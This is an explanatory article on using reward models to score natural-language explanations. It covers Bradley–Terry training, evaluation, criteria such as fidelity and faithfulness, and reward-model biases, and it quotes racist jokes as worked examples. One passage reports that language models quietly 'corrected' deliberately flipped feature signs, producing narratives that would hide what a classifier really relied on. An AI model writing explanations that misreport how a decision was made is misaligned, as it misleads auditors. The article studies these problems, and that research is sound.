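# Using reward models to evaluate natural-language explanations

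## Reward models and natural-language explanations

A reward model is a language model that takes a piece of text and returns a number. Its developers train it on people's choices between pairs of texts, so that the text people prefer tends to get the higher number. Learning a score from human feedback comes from work on game playing and robotics, and researchers applied it to text summaries before developers used it for chat assistants. To train a chat assistant, developers have it write answers, score them with the reward model, and make high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers now also use reward models to score other kinds of text, including natural-language explanations. These are a few sentences of free text that give the reasons why a classifier or moderator made a decision, or why a post has some property, such as being offensive.

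*HARM* (Vecchi, Britto and colleagues, 2026) includes two explanations of why a joke is offensive. The joke comes from a collection of social-media posts that annotators had labelled for offensiveness. Its writer claims to have painted a computer black in the hope that it would run faster, and complains that now it doesn't work. A language model wrote the first explanation using human notes on the stereotype, and it names two beliefs about Black people that the joke relies on: that they are fast, and that they do not work. The second is the researchers' toned-down rewrite, which warns that the post uses a metaphor that can call up racial stereotypes and may reinforce bias, but does not specify which stereotypes.

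For most purposes, a scorer should prefer the first explanation, which is specific, to the second, which is vague. The person who posted the joke can learn from the first what was wrong with it, and a second moderator can check the explanation against the post. The vague one would fit thousands of other jokes just as well. Yet ArmoRM, a general reward model trained on broad chat preferences, scored the specific explanation 0.0015 and the vague one 0.02954. The specific explanation has more of what Vecchi and colleagues call "explanatory fidelity". This is separate from faithfulness, which is whether an explanation reflects how a model reached its decision.

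### Scoring against a reference

Before reward models, researchers usually needed a human-written reference to score a text. BLEU, a metric for machine translation, counts how many short word sequences in a candidate text also appear in the reference. ROUGE, a metric for summaries, mostly measures how much of the reference appears in the candidate. Both work tolerably when good answers use similar wording, but good explanations often don't. For example, if the reference is "the joke relies on the stereotype that Black people do not work", the correct explanation "It calls a whole race lazy" shares almost no words with it, while the incorrect explanation "the joke does not rely on the stereotype that Black people work" shares nearly all of them.

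BERTScore, a later metric, compares embeddings, the vectors a language model uses to represent words in context, so it can treat "lazy" and "do not work" as similar. It still needs a reference, and Vecchi and colleagues cite earlier findings that it has racial, gender and religious bias, which is a problem when judging text about race and religion.

*Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) shows how poorly word overlap can match human judgement. On 7,793 summaries that people had labelled for whether the source article supported them, the word-overlap metric ROUGE-L had a correlation of only 0.13 with the human labels. Language models prompted to make the same judgement, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached between 0.42 and 0.50. A metric trained on this kind of judgement reached 0.59, although it was an older and smaller model. Judging these summaries is similar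 to judging explanations of posts, since an explanation also has to be supported by the post.

### Training on pairs

A reward model scores an answer without comparing it to a reference text. Developers build one by adding a layer to a pretrained language model. The layer turns the model's internal representation of the last token into one number, the score r. The training data consist of prompts, each with two answers and a record of which one people preferred.

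Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected such data for *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Three to five annotators compared two answers to each prompt and marked which was better and by how much, from slightly to much better. They could not rate the answers as equally good, and could avoid choosing only by marking both as too poor to compare. After cleaning, 7,118 pairs remained.

The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a rule that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any sort:

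P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. A difference of 1.0 gives 0.73, and a difference of 3.0 gives 0.95. Training then minimises the loss

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

averaged over all pairs. If the chosen text leads by 1.0, the loss is 0.31. If it trails by 1.0, the loss is 1.31. The strength of the correction on each pair is proportional to one minus the probability that the model gave to the human choice, so a pair in the wrong order moves the model a good deal and a pair that it already separates widely hardly moves it at all.

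### Scores without a zero

The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding 100 to every score changes neither the preferences nor the loss, because (r(A) + 100) − (r(B) + 100) = r(A) − r(B). Training therefore doesn't determine where zero lies. The added constant could even differ between prompts, since the two texts in a training pair always answer the same prompt. So if an explanation of one post scores 2 and an explanation of another post scores 1, the scores don't show that the first explanation is better.

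As a result, raw scores can look strange. The best model that Wang and colleagues trained gave scores from −33.50 to 2.654 on one benchmark, so a negative score from it doesn't by itself indicate a bad answer. Interconnects' *Why reward models are key for alignment* describes feeding a sentence to a public reward model one word at a time. "I love to walk" scored −0.385, and "I love to walk the dog" scored 2.305. Such models aren't trained on sentence fragments, so these jumps are weak evidence about the model's quality, but they show how hard it is to interpret a single score on its own.

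Percentages are a worse measure. Vecchi and colleagues report the computer joke's move from 0.0015 to 0.02954 as an increase of 1,761.53%. The printed scores give about 1,870%, presumably because 0.0015 has lost some digits, and a percentage that shifts by a hundred points over a lost digit is already suspect. For another joke in the same appendix, about an Ethiopian athlete, toning down the explanation raised the score from 0.0781 to 0.1215, which they report as 55.62%. The athlete joke has the smaller percentage increase but the larger absolute one, 0.043 against 0.028. Adding 1 to all four scores would change no preference, but the increases would become 2.8% for the computer joke and 4.0% for the athlete joke, reversing their order.

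ArmoRM is not a pure Bradley–Terry model, since it predicts several ratings and combines them. But the combined score still has no zero that means "no quality at all", so comparing scores by percentage isn't meaningful. The opening example shows only that ArmoRM ranked the vague text above the specific one.

### Pairwise accuracy, and what to do with ties

Since order is what the scores can be trusted to express, the usual test of a reward model looks only at order. Pairwise accuracy is the share of labelled pairs in which the text that people marked as better gets the higher score. Here are five invented pairs:

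| Pair | Score of the better text | Score of the worse text | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | right |
| 2 | 0.2 | −0.3 | right |
| 3 | −1.1 | −1.6 | right |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.7 | wrong |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | tied |

The same model's accuracy depends on how a tie is scored. Counting the tie as an error gives 3 out of 5, or 60%, and giving it half credit gives 70%. Dropping the tied pair gives 3 out of 4, or 75%. A careless "at least as high" comparison in the code counts the tie as correct and gives 80%.

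Single-score models rarely produce exact ties, because their output has many decimal places, but a language model that grades texts from 1 to 5 will produce many. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026), a benchmark tested on 24 reward models, requires the better text to score strictly higher, so ties count as errors. One of the evaluators, a small language model that grades each text separately, got 43.77%, which is below the 50% expected from guessing. Ties probably explain the low score, so the model may have failed to separate the texts rather than preferred the worse ones.

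Human annotators also produce ties. Wang and colleagues dropped the 22% of samples where the annotators' choices averaged zero, and another 10% where the choices were too far apart. Agreement between annotators rose from 0.489 in the raw data to 0.878, where 1 is perfect agreement. This filtering is sensible for training, but accuracy on the remaining pairs reflects performance on clear cases, and two competent explanations of the same post may well be close in quality.

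### Three kinds of evaluator

A single-score reward model, the kind described so far, gives each text one number. A multi-attribute reward model gives each text several named scores. The one in *HelpSteer2-Preference* scores helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and is trained on ratings of individual texts rather than on pairs. To choose between two texts, the user combines the scores, for instance with a weighted sum. The third kind is the LLM judge, a language model prompted or trained to compare or grade texts, which often writes out its reasons before giving a verdict.

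In 2024, Wang and colleagues compared three kinds of reward model: those that rate five attributes, those that give a single score, and judges that write justifications. They started each from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model, used the same prompts and answers, and tested on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 comparisons covering chat, safety and reasoning. The five-attribute model scored 92.4. A single-score model with standard training scored 91.5, and the best one, which gave strong preferences more weight and started from a model already trained to predict helpfulness, scored 94.1. The judge scored 88.1 when trained to write justifications, but 90.0 when trained only to name the winner.

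Two years later, judges have caught up with single-score models on hard comparisons. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (Wu, Zhang et al., 2026) compares many evaluators on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, a later benchmark that tests for subtle errors and for a bias toward style. Skywork-Reward-V2, a single-score model with 8 billion parameters, scored 93.7 on RewardBench and 82.6 on RM-Bench, while the paper's own 8-billion-parameter judge scored 91.9 and 88.2. *Think Twice* (2025) had found the same pattern, with a large single-score model scoring 95.1 on RewardBench but 70.9 on RM-Bench, where a reasoning judge scored 85.9.

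Wu and colleagues also ran their model in a fast mode, in which it names the winner immediately. Averaged over three benchmarks, the fast mode scored 77.6 and the reasoning mode 84.2, so written reasoning helped this model, whereas it had hurt the 2024 judge. The training probably explains much of the difference. The 2024 judge learned to imitate justifications that annotators had written, while the 2026 judge was rewarded for a correct verdict in the right format, regardless of its reasoning. This training makes it a better judge, but the reward didn't depend on whether the stated reasons were true, which is a reason not to read them as an explanation of the verdict.

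| | Single-score | Multi-attribute | Judge that writes reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation per judgement | about one token | about one token | often hundreds of tokens |
| RewardBench, 2024 (Wang and colleagues) | 94.1 | 92.4 | 88.1 |
| RM-Bench, 2026 (Wu and colleagues) | 82.6 (Skywork-Reward-V2) | 69.3 (ArmoRM) | 88.2 (their own judge) |
| Open to inspection | one number | a number for each attribute, and the weights | the written reasons |

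The 2026 row makes the newer models look better than they should, because ArmoRM dates from 2024 and other single-score models of that age in Wu and colleagues' table do only slightly better on RM-Bench. Judges also don't do better on every benchmark. On JudgeBench, which consists of difficult objective questions, Skywork-Reward-V2 scored 73.4 and the reasoning judge scored 72.4.

The *RMGAP* results may be closer to what someone scoring explanations would face. Zhou and Li wrote each prompt to call for a particular style, so the best of four answers depends on what the user asked for. Single-score models led, but the best of the 24 evaluators ordered only 69.97% of pairs correctly, and the best result for picking the right answer out of four was 49.27%. Judges did worst on writing tasks. Most of the judges in the main comparison run on a 7-billion-parameter model from 2024, and a stronger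 one might do better. Still, a high RewardBench score doesn't guarantee that an evaluator will adjust to the demands of a particular task.

Compute matters more for explanations than the table suggests. The data set that Vecchi and colleagues built contains 370,788 explanations. A judge that wrote 300 tokens about each would generate about 111 million tokens, while a reward model would need one pass over each text. A judge that only compares pairs needs 45 comparisons to cover every pairing of ten candidate explanations, but a reward model needs only ten scores to rank them.

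On these figures, the multi-attribute model looks like the weakest choice, because it uses as little compute as a single-score model but is less accurate. Its advantage is that a researcher can see that a text lost because of, say, a low safety score, and can change how much safety counts without retraining the underlying language model. HARM, the evaluator that Vecchi and colleagues propose, keeps ArmoRM's attribute scores and learns new weights for them. However, Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024) point out in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* that splitting a score into named parts doesn't show why the model gave each part its value.

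## Deciding what a good explanation must do

Before collecting pairs of explanations, someone has to decide what makes one explanation better than another. There are at least four possible criteria. Explanatory fidelity is how accurately an explanation identifies what matters in the content and why. Plausibility is how convincing a reader finds the explanation. Faithfulness, as before, is how accurately it describes how the model reached its decision. Usefulness is whether it helps a reader do something they couldn't do before, such as answer a question correctly.

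A moderator deciding whether to confirm or overturn a flag needs fidelity, because she is checking the explanation against the post. An auditor who suspects that a classifier treats some users unfairly needs faithfulness, because even an excellent analysis of the post is no evidence about the classifier. Someone appealing a removal needs both, to argue about what the post meant and whether the decision rested on something irrelevant. A student needs usefulness. Plausibility is the easiest to measure, but it mostly helps the organisation that issues the explanation, because a convincing explanation makes people more likely to accept a decision, whether or not it is right.

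| Target | Who needs it | Data that would measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Explanatory fidelity | moderator, appellant | expert notes on what the post means and whom it targets |
| Plausibility | organisation issuing the decision | readers' ratings of how convincing the text is |
| Faithfulness | auditor, appellant | the classifier's decisions on altered versions of the post |
| Usefulness | student | readers' answers before and after reading |

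Suppose a classifier flags the joke about the computer painted black, but only because it flags almost any post containing the word "black", including one about a fence. The explanation that names the two stereotypes has high fidelity, and most readers would find it convincing. But it is a false account of why the classifier flagged the joke, and it would hide the fault from an auditor. The explanation "The word 'black' triggered the flag" would be faithful, but the person who posted the joke would learn nothing from it about what was wrong with the joke.

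### Ratings against usefulness

In *Human Ratings Do Not Reflect Downstream Utility*, Kunz, Jirénius and colleagues (2022) tested whether the explanations that people rate highly are also the most useful to a separate classifier. They trained two versions of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to explain why a proposed answer to a common-sense question was right or wrong. One version only wrote explanations, while the other also predicted whether the answer was right. Three of the researchers rated the explanations for 200 random samples by answering yes-or-no questions about them. The classifier then read each question, proposed answer and explanation, and tried to pick the right answer from five.

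| | Explanation-only model | Explanation-and-label model |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the label | 51.3% | 32.0% |
| Factually correct | 44.3% | 33.3% |
| Valid reasoning | 28.5% | 10.7% |
| Adds new information | 12.6% | 21.1% |
| Classifier's accuracy with these explanations | 46.0% | 46.8% |

The raters found valid reasoning more than twice as often in the first model's explanations as in the second's, yet the classifier did equally well with either set. Without explanations, it scored only 33.8%. Kunz and colleagues suggest that the second model's made-up statements, though often false, contained words that hinted at other possible answers, but they didn't test this.

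The classifier reached 46% accuracy only after training on generated explanations. When it had trained only on human-written explanations, generated ones lowered its accuracy to 25.3% and 23.1%, worse than with no explanation. It had apparently learned to rely on explanations because the human-written ones were usually right. An explanation's usefulness therefore depends on which explanations its reader has seen before, as well as on its text.

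The evidence for a gap between ratings and usefulness comes from one data set and two small models. On a second data set, about whether one sentence follows from another, the two models' explanations got similar ratings and led to similar classifier accuracy, slightly lower than with no explanation. An explanation may also help a classifier for reasons that wouldn't help a person.

*Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?* (Joshi, Liu et al., 2023) measured how useful rationales are to people. Crowdworkers answered a question, read a language model's rationale for it, and answered again. The researchers called a rationale useful if the majority answer of five people went from wrong to right, and not useful if the majority answer was wrong after reading. If the majority answer was right both times, they recorded the result as unsure, because people may have known the answer already.

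On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several steps of reasoning, 17.8% of rationales were classed as useful, 35.0% as not useful and 47.2% as unsure. A fine-tuned T5-large answered the most questions correctly but also had the largest share of rationales that were not useful, at 44.1%. GPT-3 answered fewer questions correctly, and its share was 25.8%. The correctness of a model's answer had almost no association with the usefulness of its rationale (0.035, where 1 would be perfect). Similarity to a human-written rationale also had almost no association with usefulness (0.041 on a related measure).

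These categories are rough. "Not useful" covers both readers the rationale misled and readers who were wrong all along. On a yes-or-no question, anyone who abandons a wrong answer switches to the right one, whatever the reason. For example, one question is whether Al Capone could have read works from the Harlem Renaissance. The rationale dates that movement to the late 1600s, more than two centuries too early, but it counts as useful because most readers switched to the correct "yes".

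A better test is whether the reader can apply what they learned to other questions. Joshi and colleagues had GPT-3 write new questions related to each original, and crowdworkers checked them. Some rephrased the original, some changed it so that the answer flipped, and others needed similar reasoning about something else. People answered a new question, read the rationale for the original, and answered the new question again. Useful rationales raised accuracy, while not-useful ones often lowered it, even among people who had first answered correctly. Rationales in the unsure category did about as well as useful ones on the easier new questions, but worse on those that needed similar reasoning.

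The researchers then replaced the people with two small language models, one answering the new questions without the rationale and the other with it. Each new question gets a score:

- 1 if the answer is wrong without the rationale and right with it
- 0 if the answer is right both times
- −1 if the answer is wrong with the rationale

GEN-U, Joshi and colleagues' automatic measure of usefulness, is the score that occurs most often across the new questions. For example, if five new questions score 1, 1, 0, −1 and 1, the rationale's GEN-U is 1. Its association with usefulness to people was 0.227, well above the 0.035 for the model's own accuracy, but they still call it low. When they trained T5-large to write rationales with higher GEN-U, useful rationales rose from 15.1% to 17.0% and not-useful ones fell from 44.1% to 40.2%, but the model's accuracy fell by two percentage points. GEN-U may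 work as a rough filter, but it isn't good enough to replace a test with readers.

### Judging one aspect at a time

LLM judges are cheaper than human raters, but how far they can replace them depends on the criterion. For *ACORN*, Brassard, Heinzerling and colleagues (2024) collected 3,500 explanations of answers to common-sense questions and had five people rate each one on eight criteria, including an overall score. They then gave four language models the same task. GPT-4o did best overall, with an average correlation of 0.72 with the majority human rating. The highest correlation on any criterion was 0.93, for whether an explanation contrasts the possible answers. Correlations were lowest for whether it contains unnecessary information, where no model exceeded 0.54.

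Adding a model to a small group of human raters helped less than adding another person. Two people and a model reached a correlation of 0.83 with the original five-person majority, while three people reached 0.89. Adding a model's vote to those of three people made the result slightly worse.

Asking for "quality" without defining it is risky, as the overall ratings show. When Brassard and colleagues trained a model to predict the overall score from the other criteria, new information accounted for 58% of the feature importance and factual accuracy for 20%. Relevance accounted for 0%, but 93% of the explanations were relevant, so this criterion could hardly distinguish between them. A scorer trained on these overall ratings would therefore learn mostly to reward new information. That may suit a student, but a moderator has little use for new information that isn't grounded in the post.

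In *ChatGPT Rates Natural Language Explanation Quality Like Humans*, Huang, Kwak and colleagues (2024) tested how fine a rating scale a model can use to judge explanations. Trained graduate students rated the informativeness and clarity of 300 explanations about logic, misinformation and implicitly hateful posts from 1 to 7, and gpt-3.5-turbo did the same. When the researchers split the scale into low and high, the model's F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy with a maximum of 1, was between 0.85 and 1.00. It was between 0.64 and 0.90 with three levels, and between 0.36 and 0.58 on the full scale.

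On the two-level scale, the model did little or no better than labelling every explanation "high", at least for hateful posts. It scored 0.97 on informativeness, where that rule would have scored 0.96 because people had rated nearly all the explanations highly. On clarity, the model did slightly worse than the rule.

Having ChatGPT compare two explanations didn't solve the problem. It did a little better than people on clarity and a little worse on informativeness. For explanations of logic and hateful posts, its F1 on informativeness was below 0.40 even when the two explanations were three points apart on the seven-point scale.

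Newer models have since replaced those in both studies, and LLM judges have improved at comparing chat answers, so a current judge may well score higher. But the gap between 0.93 and 0.54 within one data set is a reason to check any new judge on the aspect that matters.

Simple text statistics are even less reliable. Cedro and Martens (2026), in *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, wrote a deliberately empty explanation, with clauses like "the outcome is what it is, because the model made a prediction". They compared it with a real explanation of a credit decision:

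| | Empty text | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of distinct word pairs (higher is better) | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Share of verbs (higher is better) | 0.19 | 0.104 |
| Share of connectives such as "therefore" (higher is better) | 0.13 | 0.096 |
| Share of distinct words (higher is better) | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Perplexity, or how unpredictable the text is to a language model (lower is better) | 17.37 | 15.10 |

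The empty text scores best on three of the five measures and is not far behind on the other two. Cedro and Martens propose seven replacement measures meant to detect a connected account of causes. One measures how much less predictable the text becomes, in terms of perplexity, when its sentences are shuffled. Shuffling raised perplexity from 15.10 to 22.89 (52%) for the real explanation and by 40% for a plain list of the same factors.

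Several of the other new metrics still depend on the old ones. The metric for connectives, for instance, divides the rate at which perplexity falls over the text by the square of the share of connectives, and lower results are better. The empty text has more connectives, so it would beat the real explanation unless its perplexity fell at least 1.8 times as fast. The researchers also didn't test the new metrics against human readers, so for now the metrics measure a style of writing, which a text can have without explaining anything.

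### What the text can't reveal

A reward model can check fidelity if its prompt includes the post. It can then, in principle, judge whether the post mentions the group that the explanation names and whether the joke depends on the stereotype, though it may do so badly.

Faithfulness, by contrast, can't be judged from the post and the explanation alone. Two classifiers might both flag the computer joke, one because of the stereotypes and the other because of the word "black". An explanation about stereotypes would be faithful only to the first. But the reward model receives the same post and explanation in both cases, so it gives the same score, and more training can't change that.

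Cedro and Martens' paper contains an accidental example in the explanations it prints from several methods for one applicant's credit prediction. The applicant's age of 22 increased the risk according to one explanation and slightly reduced it according to another. Both read well, and either could be true of some credit model, so a reader needs to know how the model used age to choose between them.

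Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, showed how little such errors affect a comparison of texts. They had language models write short narratives from tables of SHAP values, which estimate how much each input raised or lowered a prediction. In one experiment, they reversed the order of importance and flipped every sign in the table before giving it to the model. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the share of inputs ranked correctly in the narrative fell from about 0.9 to about 0.02. Yet the narratives' similarity to human-written ones fell by no more than 0.006, from about 0.92.

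The language models also changed some of the flipped signs back. Depending on the model, 15% to 31% of the signs in the narratives matched the original table instead of the flipped one, when ordinary errors would have produced about 4%. The researchers suspect that the models were avoiding implausible claims, such as that scoring goals hurts a football team's chance of an award. Here the corrections were right because the researchers had flipped the signs themselves. But if a real classifier relied on something absurd, the same tendency would produce an explanation that hides it, and a reward model trained on plausibility would encourage that tendency.

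Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues could measure the errors because they had the table of SHAP values. They used a second language model to extract the rank and direction that the narrative gave each input, and compared these with the table. In a separate test, this method caught all 60 faulty narratives and wrongly flagged only 1 of 53 correct ones. The method measures faithfulness to the table, which only approximates how the model works.

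Human explanations aren't necessarily faithful either. In *Faithfulness Beyond Plausibility*, Talsania, Shah and Dhage (2026) analysed 400 records of grading by ten expert tutors. Each record included rubric ratings and passages the tutor cited as evidence. The reconstructed grades changed substantially when the researchers left out the rubric ratings, but changed little when they left out the cited passages. The tutors may have found the passages afterwards to justify their grades, though a reconstruction can't show what they were thinking. A student can still learn from such a passage, but an auditor shouldn't treat it as the reason for the grade, and training a scorer to imitate human explanations wouldn't in itself make the scorer faithful.

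Scoring faithfulness, or training for it, therefore requires giving the reward model evidence about the model being explained, such as the classifier's decisions when "black" is replaced by "blue". With those results in the prompt, the reward model could at least check whether the explanation agrees with them.

### From a criterion to ranked pairs

Once it is clear what a good explanation must do, the next step is to write that down as a rule that two people could apply to the same pair of explanations. A moderator's rule might be "The better explanation correctly identifies the group the post targets and the belief about that group that the post relies on." A rule like "the better explanation is clearer and more insightful" would let every rater judge by a different standard.

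The second step is to write pairs that differ only in that criterion. Here are three invented explanations of the computer joke, each 17 words long:

- A: "The joke relies on the beliefs that Black people are fast and that they do not work."
- B: "The joke relies on some widely held beliefs about a group of people and how they behave."
- C: "The joke relies on the beliefs that old people are slow and that they do not learn."

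A should score higher than both B and C. Comparing A with B tests whether a scorer rates a specific explanation above a vague one, and comparing A with C tests whether the details have to be right. A scorer that rewards any specific claim would pass the first test and fail the second. A scorer might also rate B above A just because A repeats unpleasant beliefs and B doesn't, so the comparison with C, which also repeats them, is needed.

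It is hard to edit a text in only one respect. Brassard and colleagues prompted GPT-3.5 to improve the fluency of some explanations without changing their content. In one group, the share that raters called well written rose from 34% to 72%, but the average rating for new information also rose, from 0.32 to 0.42 on a scale of 0 to 3. Only a subset of the originals was edited, which may account for some of the change. It is still worth having someone check each pair for accidental differences before anyone ranks it.

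The third step is to have people rank the pairs, as Vecchi and colleagues did with explanations of offensive posts. Raters should see the post, get the texts in random order and not know who wrote them. They also need training. Huang and colleagues first tried experienced crowdworkers, whose agreement was only 0.139 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Trained graduate students who had passed a test reached 0.721. For usefulness, the better text should be the one that helps more readers answer new questions correctly, since raters' opinions aren't enough.

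Finally, the dataset should keep every annotator's vote, because agreement may be lowest on good explanations, which a scorer most needs to tell apart. In Kunz and colleagues' study, agreement about whether the reasoning was valid was 0.48 and 0.43 for the two models' explanations of common-sense answers, but 0.18 for the human-written ones. Majority labels lose this information, since a 3–2 vote and a 5–0 vote produce the same label. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 60% preference corresponds to a score difference of 0.41, but training on the majority label alone keeps pushing the two scores apart.

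Researchers should also record who cast each vote. If moderators usually choose one text and members of the targeted group usually choose the other, the disagreement is systematic. The two groups probably want different things from an explanation, so each needs its own criterion and pairs.

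## Where general preference scores are used outside chat, and why they misfit

Ranking pairs of explanations by hand is slow, so researchers often start with an existing general reward model. Outside chat, they use such models to pick the best of several candidate texts, filter machine-written training data, and compare the systems that wrote the texts.

### Picking, filtering and comparing

In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user keeps the one with the highest score. This only requires the scores to put answers to the same prompt in the right order, which is what Bradley–Terry training aims for.

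When a reward model picks the best of several answers, giving it more answers can make its choice worse. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li et al., 2024) sampled 32 answers to each of a set of questions with checkable solutions, then measured how often the top-scoring answer was right as the number of answers to choose from rose from 1 to 32. On programming problems, many reward models picked worse answers once that number passed a certain point. A larger pool is more likely to contain a right answer, but also a wrong answer that the reward model overrates.

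Developers also use these scores to filter training data, and any errors in the scores carry over into the model trained on that data. Frick and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B write 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, then used each of nine reward models to pick a better and a worse answer to every prompt. They trained a copy of Llama on each reward model's picks and collected 12,190 votes from people who compared answers without knowing which model had written them. The best copy got a rating of 1216, and the original Llama got 1178. Four copies got ratings between 1172 and 1176, so training on those reward models' picks had no measurable benefit.

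To compare systems, a researcher scores many texts from each and averages the scores, sometimes after converting them to ranks within each prompt, as Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) do in *REWARDBENCH 2*. The resulting comparison can be accurate even when the reward model is often wrong about individual texts. Frick and colleagues compared reward models with 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, where people choose between answers from two anonymous language models. Athene-RM-70B, a large reward model, agreed with only 66.6% of individual votes, but its ranking of the 20 language models had a correlation of 0.93 with the ranking from the votes.

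Averaging over thousands of texts cancels out random errors but not systematic ones. If a reward model gives lower scores to explanations that name a stereotype, the system that names stereotypes most accurately could come last, no matter how many posts the researcher includes.

### Summaries, translations and expert questions

In Gehrmann's test on summaries, the trained metric that beat the prompted judges had the advantage of training on judgements from the same collection, so it may have learned the annotators' habits as well as the task. Gehrmann also acknowledges that other researchers found the opposite in similar tests.

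The results on translation are more mixed. Gehrmann used pairs of translations that human evaluators had rated, keeping only the pairs with close ratings. He compared CometKiwi, a translation metric from 2022 with 550 million parameters, with the two best language models from an earlier test. The table shows how often each evaluator chose the translation that people had rated higher:

| Direction | GPT-4o | Aya Expanse 32B | CometKiwi |
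|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 71% | 62% | 59% |
| English to German | 61% | 69% | 68% |
| Chinese to English | 77% | 76% | 59% |
| English to Chinese | 80% | 79% | 86% |

CometKiwi, a small specialised metric, does as well as or better than much larger models on translations out of English, the results Gehrmann emphasises. But averaged over all four directions, it scores 68% and GPT-4o scores 72%. Whether a specialised scorer is the better choice can therefore depend on the language, even on the same task.

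These comparisons involve prompted language models, so they are only indirect evidence about reward models trained on preferences. Frick and colleagues tested nine such reward models on pairs of answers, one right and one wrong. The reward models chose the right answer 63% to 79% of the time on competition mathematics, but only 53% to 59% of the time on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where guessing would give 50%. The best prompted judge, Claude 3.5, reached 63% on GPQA.

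All of these models date from 2024, and newer ones encode more scientific knowledge. The study also didn't include an evaluator trained on science questions, which might have done no better. Still, someone scoring explanations of medical diagnoses can't assume that a reward model that does well on chat will detect a confidently stated mistake.

### Labels for a different question

One cause of misfit is that chat preferences record which answer someone would rather receive, and that isn't always the answer that works for the new task.

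Tutoring is a simple example. Suppose a student writes that 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5 and asks whether this is right. One reply gives the correct sum, 5/6, and shows the working. Another asks her whether 2/5 is larger or smaller than 1/2. A chat annotator would probably choose the complete answer, while a tutor might choose the question, because it lets the student find her own mistake. A reward model trained on the annotator's choices would score the complete answer higher. Collecting more labels of the same kind wouldn't help, because the annotator didn't make an error.

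Malik and colleagues measured how much the choice of preference data matters. They trained reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, using two public collections of preference data. The Tulu collection has 270,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4o, and the Skywork collection has 80,000 taken from existing preference data sets. They tested the reward models on their own benchmark, RewardBench 2, where "factuality" means scoring an accurate answer above inaccurate ones, and "focus" means scoring an answer to the question above off-topic ones.

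| Preference data | Average of six areas | Factuality | Safety | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 69.4 | 75.4 | 86.7 | 76.2 |
| Skywork | 70.5 | 62.5 | 92.0 | 92.3 |
| Both | 72.8 | 74.3 | 89.6 | 90.7 |

The averages for Tulu and Skywork differ by about one point, but their factuality scores differ by 13 points and their focus scores by 16. For checking whether an explanation makes false claims, the model with the lower average looks like the better choice. Combining the collections gives most of the benefit of each, but it can't add a kind of judgement that neither contains.

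### The cost of naming harm

Safety training can lower the scores of explanations that mention harmful content. When developers collect preferences to make an assistant harmless, annotators reject answers that contain slurs or hateful claims. The names of minority groups appear more often in these rejected answers than in the preferred ones. Training lowers the score of features that are more common in rejected answers, which can include the group's name as well as the hatred. This can lower the score of an accurate explanation of a racist joke, which has to use much of the same vocabulary.

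*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) tested ten open reward models, including ArmoRM, for this effect. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary (about 128,000 or 256,000 words and word fragments) as an answer to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The paper then ranked the tokens by score.

In one small model, "LOVE" was among the highest-scoring tokens. The lowest included slurs and words for violence, but also "blacks" and "pathologist". In another model from the same developer, "freedom" scored highest, and "homosexuals" scored −11.31, below "jihadists" at −11.06. The researchers suggest that these groups' names appeared disproportionately in unsafe or rejected answers in the training data. They also found low scores for longer token sequences that referred to gay people, Black people and Jews.

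A low score for "blacks" is weak evidence of bias on its own, because the word is a strange answer to the question and is often derogatory as a noun. Scoring gay people below jihadists is harder to explain without bias.

However, the models' scores for unpleasant words depend partly on the prompt. When Christian and colleagues changed the prompt to ask for the worst thing ever, words with negative meanings got higher scores. The instruction that accompanies an explanation may therefore strongly affect its score. Given only "Describe this post", a reward model might penalise a stereotype that it would accept after "Explain which stereotype makes this post offensive".

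A few tokens scored well under both prompts, including noncommittal answers such as "depends" and refusals such as "impossible". This may help explain how a vague explanation can outscore a specific one, since noncommittal wording can score well regardless of the prompt.

Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Preference Representations*, tested what information reward models hold internally by training a small classifier on each fixed reward model's internal representation of an answer to predict properties such as harmfulness and coherence. The classifier identified harmfulness with 80.4% accuracy using their own baseline reward model, built on Llama 3.1 8B, and 90.9% using GPM, which was built on the same Llama but trained on large-scale preference data. On the other five properties, such as helpfulness and correctness, GPM's advantage was only two to five points.

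This fits the idea that general preference training makes a model especially sensitive to harm. But the classifier shows only that the information is present, and the reward model may give it little weight in the final score.

The effect may also differ between groups. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), which covers 27 reward models, five in depth, reports that leading reward models favour text that contradicts stereotypes about race and religion but favour text that repeats stereotypes about gender and profession. These tendencies nearly cancel when averaged, so a model can appear neutral when it isn't. The test texts weren't explanations, but the result is a good reason to report a scorer's accuracy separately for each targeted group.

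### Length, style and familiar words

A reward model can also learn shortcuts. The Bradley–Terry loss falls whenever the model uses a feature that separates preferred answers from rejected ones, even if that feature is a bad reason for the preference. If longer answers are usually preferred because they contain more information, the model can learn to reward length itself, and will then also reward padding.

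Frick and colleagues' results on programming problems show how poorly reward models can do outside chat. Their baseline NaiveVerbosityModel, which, judging by its name, gives longer answers higher scores, chose the correct program only 31% of the time. Always choosing the shorter answer would therefore have been right about 69% of the time, barring ties. Eight of the nine trained reward models did worse than that, and one of those eight, InternLM2-7B-Reward, scored 44%, worse than guessing.

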